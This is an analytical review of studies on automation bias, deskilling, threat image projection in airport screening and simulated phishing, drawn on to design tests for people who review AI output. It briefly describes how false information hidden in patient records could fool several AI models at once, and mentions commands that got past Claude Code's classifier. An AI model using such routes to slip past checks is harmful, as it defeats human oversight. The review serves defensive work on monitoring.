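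The trial shows that trained doctors still follow wrong advice. It can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Researchers would have to give the same mix of correct and flawed suggestions to untrained doctors and check whether they lost more than the 14 points that trained doctors lost. If they lost 25, for example, the course would have prevented nearly half the harm.

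*Augmentation or erosion* makes the same criticism and discusses no other randomised trial on whether training protects doctors. Its author searched four databases up to August 2026 but left out preprints and did not aim for complete coverage. We know a trial with a less-trained comparison group is feasible because Skitka and colleagues ran one with students about 25 years ago. Students given a short explanation of automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions.

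### What trained doctors gain from a chatbot

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which 58 doctors who had taken AI training worked through up to six cases. Those with access to a chatbot scored 71.4% for their reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so even after training they did not make full use of its advice.

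The researchers conclude that AI education is critical, but both of their groups had received it. Goh and colleagues, whose work *Augmentation or erosion* summarises, gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 50 doctors without testing any training. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. That small gain is only weak evidence that training matters, because Goh's doctors already did well with conventional resources and had much less to gain than doctors who started at 42.6%. The course may have taught people to use a chatbot better, but noticing when it is wrong is a different skill, which a course could leave unchanged.

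Medical students had trouble with the second skill even after a lecture on AI's limits. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot improved the answers of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups rated it more influential than did the 94 whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. This study also lacked an untrained group.

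### Warnings at the moment of decision

In a later trial, an on-screen warning helped doctors who had already been trained in AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 such doctors who diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each suggestion. The rating was the average of scores from three AI models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the suggestions (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

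A traffic light varies from case to case, unlike the fixed "Verify" label in Skitka's experiment, so it directs attention to the suggestions that most need checking. But the trial tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so it can't show which helped.

The result may also overstate how well the traffic light works as a security measure. The researchers altered ChatGPT's suggestions but had no reason to alter the other three models, which could therefore expose the planted errors. Models may be worse at catching errors that they tend to share. An attacker who hides false information in a patient's records could mislead all four models, and the doctor would then see a wrong suggestion with a green light beside it.

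### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The most encouraging evidence about education comes from the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets a task that members of the public in nine countries had done three years earlier. They compared the cadets with the 702 earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

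Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants also read that the adviser's extensive testing and training was either complete or still in progress.

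Kahn and colleagues counted participants as showing automation bias if they switched to the AI's wrong answer. The researchers measured this only in the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice.

| Behaviour in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
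| Did not switch after correct AI advice, out of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the better measure, because nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. It allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. On this measure too, cadets made fewer than half as many errors as the public. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Cadets' odds of an error were about 61% lower than the public's, with a plausible range of 19% to 81%.

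Kahn and colleagues call the behaviour in the last row algorithm aversion, a form of under-reliance. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. But the count appears to include participants whose first answer was already right, and keeping an answer that matches the AI's is not aversion. The 45% is therefore weak evidence of how often either group rejected good advice. The experiment also didn't test omission errors, since participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

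### Whether education explains the cadets' results

Part of the case for education is that all cadets study military technology and decision-making, and West Point teaches every cadet to work with AI tools. Cadets also have a strong incentive to learn, because they expect to use AI in combat.

The cadets' attitudes fit this account. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. Among the public, agreement that AI is more accurate than people exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement led by seven. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), as people with calibrated trust should, while the public hardly distinguished between advisers that had been thoroughly tested and those that had not.

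Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference. The cadets and the public sample differed in many other ways. West Point selects its students, and those who are careful and resistant to pressure may have been so before they arrived. The cadets were 72% male, against 43% of the public sample, and more of them studied science or engineering. They all attended one American institution, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. Only 45% of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

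The surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and chatbots became widely used in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The task may not depend on such knowledge, but people who have seen chatbots make mistakes may treat any AI's advice differently.

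Differences in skill and effort are perhaps a more serious problem. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. Some of the public may also have paid little attention, which would explain why they ignored what they were told about testing. The adjusted comparison takes practice scores into account, but five rounds are a crude measure of a person's ability.

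The study's analysis gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. When the analysis controlled for whether participants were cadets, neither their AI background nor their attitudes to AI predicted whether they followed wrong advice. The background measure was rough, with only two quiz questions on factual knowledge, so the analysis could have missed a real effect. Still, general military training, selection or effort explains the result at least as well as AI education.

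A little knowledge of AI might even do harm. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier analysis of the full public survey found that automation bias varied with AI experience in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it. A short introductory course could leave staff similarly overconfident. West Point could test much of this by giving cadets the task on arrival and again after their AI classes. If new cadets already resisted wrong advice as well as older ones, selection would be the more likely explanation.

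### Lower detection after AI arrived

Education about AI also can't help a reviewer who has lost the skill needed to spot its errors. The reviewers in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) were 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days.

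The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). This study is evidently the source of the figure of about 6% in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In relative terms the fall was 21%, which would reduce the reviewer's catch rate in the earlier example from 80% to about 63%, rather than to the 75% that a 6% relative fall would give.

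A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found. Budzyń and colleagues still found a significant fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but Zhou thinks that unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain.

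Much of the fall also came from one centre, where detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a rate closer to average in the next, an effect called regression to the mean. Without that centre, the fall is about 4.5 points and could be due to chance.

Doctors using the AI also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients (25.3%) than they had before it was introduced (28.4%). Since randomised trials generally find that such tools raise detection, this suggests that something else was lowering it for all patients in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that doctors in earlier trials may also have become worse at working without AI, which would have made the tools look more useful than they were. Data from similar centres that did not introduce AI could help to decide between these explanations. If their detection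 rates also fell in early 2022, AI was probably not the main cause.

### A trial that found no lasting loss

A longer study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

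| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the results make a fall as steep as the main Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller fall remains plausible. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in that phase.

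The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline disappears once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the tool enough to lose skill. It did not raise their detection rate, and some doctors found its alerts disturbing.

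### Retraining and practice without AI

The right remedy depends on what declined. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, they still know what an adenoma looks like, and a refresher course on adenomas would address the wrong problem. Practice without AI may not be enough either, because the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced.

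People can also lose skills through long disuse, and practice is more likely to help with this. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. New staff may never acquire the skills. The same article reports a trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on finding errors in code, which is a skill that reviewers of AI-written code need. For beginners, the priority is to learn the work without AI first, since retraining can't restore a skill they never had.

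Security teams need unaided skill when an outage or an attacker disables the AI, and when the AI is wrong. Practising with the AI switched off prepares people mainly for the first situation. In an eye-tracking study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of a set of cancers when they worked alone, but 39% when they used an AI that failed to mark those cancers. They had the skill to find more, but did not use it when the AI gave no prompt. Retraining therefore needs exercises in which the AI is on and wrong, as well as exercises without it.

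Nobody has established how often to retrain. According to the Scientific American article, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, said in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". *Augmentation or erosion* proposes regular audits of how well people work without AI, though its author notes that this still needs testing. An organisation could test its staff on seeded cases before it introduces an AI system, repeat the test every few months, and retrain when the catch rate falls. Each round would need about 110 bad cases to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 63%. Few organisations could give one reviewer that many, but a team of 11 could review ten each.

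## Fictional threats in airport baggage screening

Many airports test their screeners, the officers who check X-ray images of baggage, during ordinary work. They use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require it. Screeners see these planted threats for as long as they do the job, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw one planted command.

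### How the software works

The software picks a recorded image of a threat from a library and chooses its position and angle. It then blends the threat into the image of a bag passing through the machine, matching the threat's colour and brightness to whatever it overlaps. The screener has a limited time to respond.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages that screeners receive immediately. Screeners who report an inserted threat learn that it was a projected image, and those who overlook it learn that they missed one. If they report a threat in a bag where the software inserted nothing, they are told so and must treat the suspicion as real.

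The software also records each response, and the airport calculates each screener's catch rate. At many airports, a European Union rule requires screeners who fall below a minimum rate to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A fair record needs many images, because a screener who catches 88 of 100 inserted threats could have a true catch rate from about 80% to 93%.

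### Why airports insert threats

People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, mainly because they become less willing to report one. Suppose one bag in a million contains a real threat and a screener checks 200,000 bags a year. That screener would see a real threat about once every five years. If the software inserts a fictional threat into one image in 50, the same screener would see 4,000 fictional threats a year, or about 20,000 for every real one.

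The threshold formula from the opening section shows how much this could change a screener's decisions. Suppose the screener treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a needless search. With only real threats, the odds that a bag is harmless are about a million to one, so the screener should report a bag only if the evidence is at least 10,000 times as likely from a dangerous bag as from a harmless one. With inserted threats, the odds fall to 49 to 1 and the threshold to about 0.5. The screener should then report some bags even though a harmless bag would be slightly more likely to produce the image. Screeners don't do this calculation at a checkpoint, but people's behaviour shifts in the same direction.

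Inserted threats also give screeners a personal reason to look carefully, because a missed image counts against their own record within seconds.

Screeners who report threats more readily also raise more false alarms. The "discriminating" reviewer in the opening section caught 80% of bad cases with a false alarm rate of 5%. If the same reviewer flagged fewer cases to cut false alarms to 1%, they would catch only about 57%. Inserting fictional threats pushes screeners back towards the 80%, without necessarily making them better at telling bombs from harmless items.

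### What a screener's score measures

Screeners at a large European airport caught 88% of the fictional threats inserted into X-ray images, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) cites earlier research for the view that threat image projection improves detection. The paper's experiment did not test this, and an 88% catch rate without a comparison group can't show how much screeners learned from the feedback. A better test would show inserted threats to some groups of screeners more often than to others, then compare how many physical test items each group finds.

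Some inserted images look fake. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 images from the airport. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They also thought that 26% showed something no terrorist would do, such as placing a gun on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images. Most of the problems were in images of loose items in trays, 65% of which had at least one, compared with 8% of images of bags and suitcases.

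Screeners might learn to spot bad editing instead of bombs. To test this, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 other screeners search the same images, with and without the inserted threats. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but only by about 6.5 percentage points. Without the odd angles, the airport's overall miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because people notice that flaw only after they have seen the threat.

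Easy bags distort the scores much more. The software often puts a threat in a nearly empty bag or tray, while a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered one. Leaving out the simplest images lowered the catch rate by about 10 points. A fall from 88% to 78%, for example, would nearly double the misses.

Screeners may also learn to recognize the threats in the library. At this airport, the software showed each threat an average of 376 times in a year. If there were several hundred screeners, each would see a given threat about once, but members of a small team would see it many times. A high score could then partly reflect memory, which would not help them detect a bomb of a new design.

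### Covert government tests

In covert tests, testers try to carry weapons or fake bombs through a checkpoint. The published results are far worse than the scores from inserted images. ABC News reported in 2015 that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed 67 of 70 such tests, according to officials briefed on the classified findings. This is a catch rate of 4%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 12%. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that a source, asked whether the failure rate in a later round was 80%, said that was "in the ballpark".

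The official figures are secret, so these numbers come from unnamed sources. But John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the 2015 tests, called the results "troubling and disappointing" in *Frustrated Travelers* (2016), his Senate testimony.

The 88% and 4% figures come from different countries, and covert tests cover the whole checkpoint, so the gap between them does not measure how much inserted images exaggerate screeners' skill with X-rays. In one of the 2015 tests, an agent set off the metal detector, and the officers who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Inserted X-ray images could not have revealed that weakness. Roth's office was also testing the software in body scanners. A good score at one stage of a process is little evidence that an attacker can't get round that stage.

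Covert tests also have problems. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined results from about 12,000 tests that one TSA office ran in a single year. GAO found that the office could not ensure the quality of its results and chose which threats to test largely by professional judgement rather than TSA's own risk assessments. Another TSA office ran better tests, but TSA formally resolved none of the nine security weaknesses that the office submitted for repair between 2015 and September 2018. TSA took up to seven months to decide who was responsible for some of them.

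### When a machine marks the bombs

Many airports now also have software that scans for explosives and draws a red frame around anything suspicious. In some countries, any bag with a frame goes straight to a manual search. In others, the screener decides whether a search is needed. Experiments on this second arrangement give unusually direct evidence of how professionals respond when the software flags something and when it doesn't.

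Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with three versions of such software. One resembled the machines then in use, one raised fewer false alarms but missed more bombs, and one was active for only a quarter of bags. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, gives the main results:

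| Software | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like machines in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were right, but matching trust to accuracy in this way is a poor rule when a miss could destroy an aircraft. Even if only 30% of alarms are right, screeners should search after every alarm. With the first version of the software, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives, which have no wires or battery and can look like a harmless lump. Researchers call this kind of under-reliance the cry-wolf effect.

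The effect could be worse at a real checkpoint, where correct alarms are much rarer than in the experiment. With one bomb in a million bags, the first version would be right about once in 230,000 alarms.

Screeners acted on correct alarms more often than on false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. They also found 79% to 88% of complete bombs with every version of the machine, including the one that marked only 21% of them. They were most likely to dismiss alarms for the threats they found hardest, where they most needed the machine's help.

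The opposite fault appeared when bombs were harder to see. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, hid bombs inside laptops and other electronic devices. The software marked 12 of the 16 bombs. Some screeners saw the devices separately in trays, and others saw them packed in bags. The table shows how often the screeners reported a threat.

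| Image | Device in a tray | Device in a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, marked | 58% | 46% |
| Bomb, not marked | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless, marked | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless, not marked | 9% | 3% |

When the software missed a bomb in a bag, screeners also missed it 82% of the time. Huegli and colleagues plausibly attribute this to over-reliance on the software. But the four bombs the software missed may simply have been harder to see, and the published results do not include how often screeners without the software found them.

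The false alarms suggest another part of the explanation, which is that packing the device in a bag made screeners much less willing to report a bomb. It hardly changed how well they could tell a bomb from a harmless device, since sensitivity (*d′*) on unmarked images was about 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags. Analysts who saw a "not malicious" verdict in Microsoft's phishing trial showed the same pattern. Telling such reviewers to report weaker suspicions may achieve more than telling them to look harder, provided that someone has time for the extra searches.

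A later experiment had more encouraging results for bombs but also revealed a new problem. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 99 screeners whose software marked 75% of bombs. The screeners found at least 90% of all bombs, so even if they found every marked bomb, they must have caught at least 60% of those the software missed. The bombs were not built into electronics, and trained screeners know what the wires and detonators of such bombs look like.

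Some frames, however, marked a harmless object in a bag that had a knife elsewhere. The knife detection rate was about 8 percentage points lower for screeners who saw these misplaced alarms than for those whose false alarms were all on harmless bags. Perhaps they stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. A programmer could make the same mistake with an AI reviewer that highlights one doubtful line of code but not a worse one further down.

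Huegli and colleagues recommend that airports manually search every bag the software marks. An earlier experiment, *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, supports this, since automatic referral detected more threats than leaving the decision to screeners, though with slightly more false alarms. Searching 20% of bags would be impractical, but 5% appears manageable without extra staff, and newer 3D scanners may soon bring false alarms below that level. Screeners would still have to examine unmarked bags for bombs the software misses.

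As detection software improves, screeners will trust it more, both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. But it is likely to improve more for some threats than for others. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, which provides X-ray images for developing AI detectors, explains that guns and knives have definite shapes that software can learn, while bombs hidden in phones or laptops vary widely and can closely mimic ordinary devices. Screeners also find those bombs hard to detect, so, as with the commands that got past Claude Code's classifier, people perform worst on the cases where the software is least reliable. An airport that uses both methods should therefore insert some fictional threats that the software leaves unmarked, and place them in cluttered bags.

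Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, co-wrote most of these studies, and CASRA supplied the images and simulator for the 2025 experiment. The threats were also far more common than in real baggage. Tests by other groups, with rarer threats, would make the results more certain.

### Planting errors for reviewers of AI output

Inserted threats are safe because they exist only on the screen, and Anthropic's planted commands were harmless for the same reason. A planted error in a medical report or a payment recommendation could cause harm if released, so the system would have to hold back the altered version, restore the original as soon as the reviewer responds, and release nothing if the reviewer never responds.

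Making the test errors realistic takes more work. The best ones are probably the AI's own past mistakes and known attacks, placed in both simple and complicated cases. An inserted sentence in a different style could give the test away, just as a bomb at an odd angle can in a baggage image. Airports can avoid such flaws by preparing and checking complete images in advance, but only where screeners can't see that the real bag doesn't match the image. For the same reason, prepared cases would suit a reviewer who handles strangers' claims better than a programmer who knows the project. Organisations would also need to keep adding new errors, because reviewers will remember the old ones.

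Reviewers need immediate feedback for safety as well as learning. When planted threats outnumber real ones by 20,000 to one, a reviewer who notices a real attack will naturally assume that it is another test. If they immediately see a message that the system planted nothing, they know to treat the attack as real. The reviewer's record should also include needless rejections. A second person would have to confirm these, since a rejected output with no planted error may still be wrong.

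The method works best where there is a lot to review. If one command in 50 is planted, someone who approves 200 commands a day would see four planted ones daily and have results for 100 after five weeks. At the same rate, someone who reviews ten long reports a week would need almost ten years to reach 100. An organisation could then plant errors more often, pool a whole team's results or hold separate practice sessions. Companies that send their staff simulated phishing emails face a similar choice about how often to test.

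## Simulated phishing at a large hospital system

Phishing uses deceptive messages, usually emails, to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations and record who clicks. Employees who click usually land on a web page that explains their mistake, which is called embedded training. These exercises teach people to be suspicious of messages, not AI output, so they can't show whether training reduces over-trust in machines. They are still useful evidence on how well simulated attacks work as training, because researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of people in their ordinary jobs, often with an untrained control group.

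### Ten emails over eight months

One of the most detailed tests of phishing training took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 19,789 employees, who each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The study used ten different emails, and their order varied between employees.

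The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page. The page contained either static text or interactive questions, and its advice was either general or adapted to the email they had clicked on. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page that did not mention phishing. For seven of the emails, the table shows how many employees clicked.

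| Subject of the email | Control group | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Averaged over all ten emails, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far smaller than the differences in click rates between emails.

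Suppose 1,000 staff receive an email that fools 30% of people. About 300 would click without training, and about 280 would click if training cut the rate by 2 percentage points. That is a larger reduction than the training achieved on the vacation email, where the trained groups averaged only about three fewer clicks per 1,000 people than the control group. An attacker who needs only one click could email just five people. The chance that at least one of them clicks is 83% at a click rate of 30%, and 81% at 28%.

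The average understates the page's effect on people who saw it, because only employees who had clicked could see it. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. If the page helped only those who saw it, an overall drop of 1.7 points means it lowered their click rate by more than 3 points, which is still a modest effect.

Employees also had to take an online security course every year, and how recently they had taken it made no measurable difference to whether they clicked. Nobody was exempt, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison and instead looked at how long ago each employee had taken the course. Earlier studies had found that people forget such courses within months, so if the course helped, the odds of clicking should have risen as time passed. They fell by an estimated 0.2% for every 30 days since the course (95% interval 0% to 0.4%).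 This method would miss a benefit that lasted for years or one that disappeared within days.

### People who finished the training

More than half of visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the material in only 24% of visits. In a typical month, about 10% of staff clicked a simulated phishing link, so about 2% to 3% of a trained group would have finished a lesson. Employees completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't explain the low completion rate.

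Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later simulated phishing email than those who had been offered one but never finished it. The lesson may explain this difference, but so may the employees' own habits, because the hospital assigned the type of lesson at random but employees chose whether to finish it. Conscientious people may be more likely both to answer all the questions and to read their email carefully, in which case they would have clicked less even without a lesson.

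Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. They point out that employees who completed a static lesson did no better than those who abandoned one, although conscientious people should have been more likely to finish those too. The argument has some force, but employees could finish a static lesson just by clicking a button at the bottom of the page, while they had to answer every question to finish an interactive one. Finishing an interactive lesson was therefore a stricter test of conscientiousness.

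The random assignment also can't show whether finishing an interactive lesson helps. Average click rates were about 12% in both the static and the interactive groups, but so few people finished an interactive lesson that a real 19% benefit for them would hardly have changed their group's average. A better experiment would pick some employees at random, give them working time to finish the lesson, and compare everyone picked with everyone else.

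### Why the control group matters

An organisation can't judge its training by a falling click rate, because the rate depends heavily on which email it sends. If the hospital had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December, its click rate would have dropped by about 94% even if nobody had learned anything. A researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests*, warned that companies can get “any result you want by adjusting the emails you send out”.

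This is the main weakness of the figures that training companies publish. KnowBe4 (2026), which sells phishing training and supplied the hospital's annual course, reports on 14.8 million users at 64,000 organisations. On average, 33.2% of employees were likely to fall for a simulated email before training, 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year. The company calls this a 79% reduction, although a fall from 33.2% to 4.2% is 87%. It mentions no control group in its announcement. Staff may have become better at spotting phishing, or only at recognising the company's test emails. Organisations that continued training for a year may also differ from those that stopped.

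Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, tested a stricter programme. More than 1,300 employees of 20 related European companies received up to ten simulated emails in 2024, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of attacks that succeeded halved within six months. But the same rule applied to everyone, so there was no comparison group. The emails' success rates also ranged from 0% to 36%, so a shift towards emails that were easier to spot could have produced much of the improvement.

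A control group solves this problem only if it receives the same emails at the same time as the trained groups. It must also be large enough, as a trial at an American financial technology company shows. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned employees to a video lecture with a quiz, the same lecture plus interactive exercises, or no training until after the test. Each of the 12,511 employees who completed the study then received one simulated phishing email. The click rates were 10.6% after the lecture, 10.4% after the lecture with exercises, and 9.8% without training.

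This trial gives more direct evidence on formal courses than the hospital study, because it included a group who had not taken the course. But that group had only 462 people, because the company had to train nearly everyone to meet its legal obligations. The trained employees' click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percentage points lower to 3.5 points higher than the untrained group's. The paper's title is therefore too strong, because the trial can't rule out a benefit like the one at UC San Diego Health.

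Training may also have helped against the most deceptive emails. The click rate rose from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones, and this rise was about 9 to 10 points smaller for trained staff than for untrained staff. But part of that difference came from trained staff clicking on easy emails more often than untrained staff did. Probably fewer than 200 untrained staff received a hard email, so the pattern needs to be confirmed.

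An earlier result from the same research shows how small samples can mislead. In *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), a poster covering about 4,000 people, Rozema and Davis wrote that interactive training had increased reports of suspicious emails by 37%. In the full trial the increase was 11%, from 8.9% to 9.9%, and could easily have been due to chance.

### Lessons and reminders

Training pages may even do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated emails over 15 months to more than 14,000 employees of a large company. Half the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email, but could ignore its lessons. This half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 27% more often.

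False reassurance may explain the extra clicks. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. The survey can't show that this feeling caused the extra clicks, but the answers are a good reason to check how people understand a training message before sending it to thousands of them.

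*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a benefit in a later experiment with 4,554 employees and examines what caused it. Participants received three simulated phishing emails over about six weeks. Some groups saw a training page as soon as they entered a password, while others received a link to it the next morning. Some people instead got an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The table shows how many of the people who entered a password at least once did so on two or all three of the emails.

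| What people received after a mistake | Two emails | All three emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training page the next day | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page at once and warning email | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning, which taught nothing about phishing, worked at least as well as the lesson. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from being reminded of the threat. Interviews with 25 of the employees support this. Almost none had gone through the training material, and the few who did said they already knew it. Several interviewees blamed their mistakes on the number of emails they had to get through. One was certain that two of the emails were bad but opened them anyway, so some people may take less care when they suspect a test.

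The warning may have worked because it went to the manager. The experiment could not rule this out, because no group received a reminder without a training page or a threat. Compulsory training brought no further benefit for people who had failed twice, but only about 20 people in the warnings-only group had failed twice, far too few to detect any but a very large effect. Promising a box of chocolates for reporting a simulated email did not increase reporting.

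The results of the three trials of training pages are easier to reconcile if reminders are what helps. Pages reduced repeated mistakes when emails came about every two weeks, had a small benefit when they came monthly, and did harm when they came about every two months. Lain and colleagues suggest that in the studies that found no benefit, the emails were too far apart for the extra alertness to last. The three trials can't establish that the interval explains the results, because their staff and emails also differed, but an organisation could test this by randomly assigning people to different intervals.

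Reminders will probably not do much for the people who click most often. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as their skills or the pressures of their jobs. Apart from these differences, clicking and then seeing the page that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

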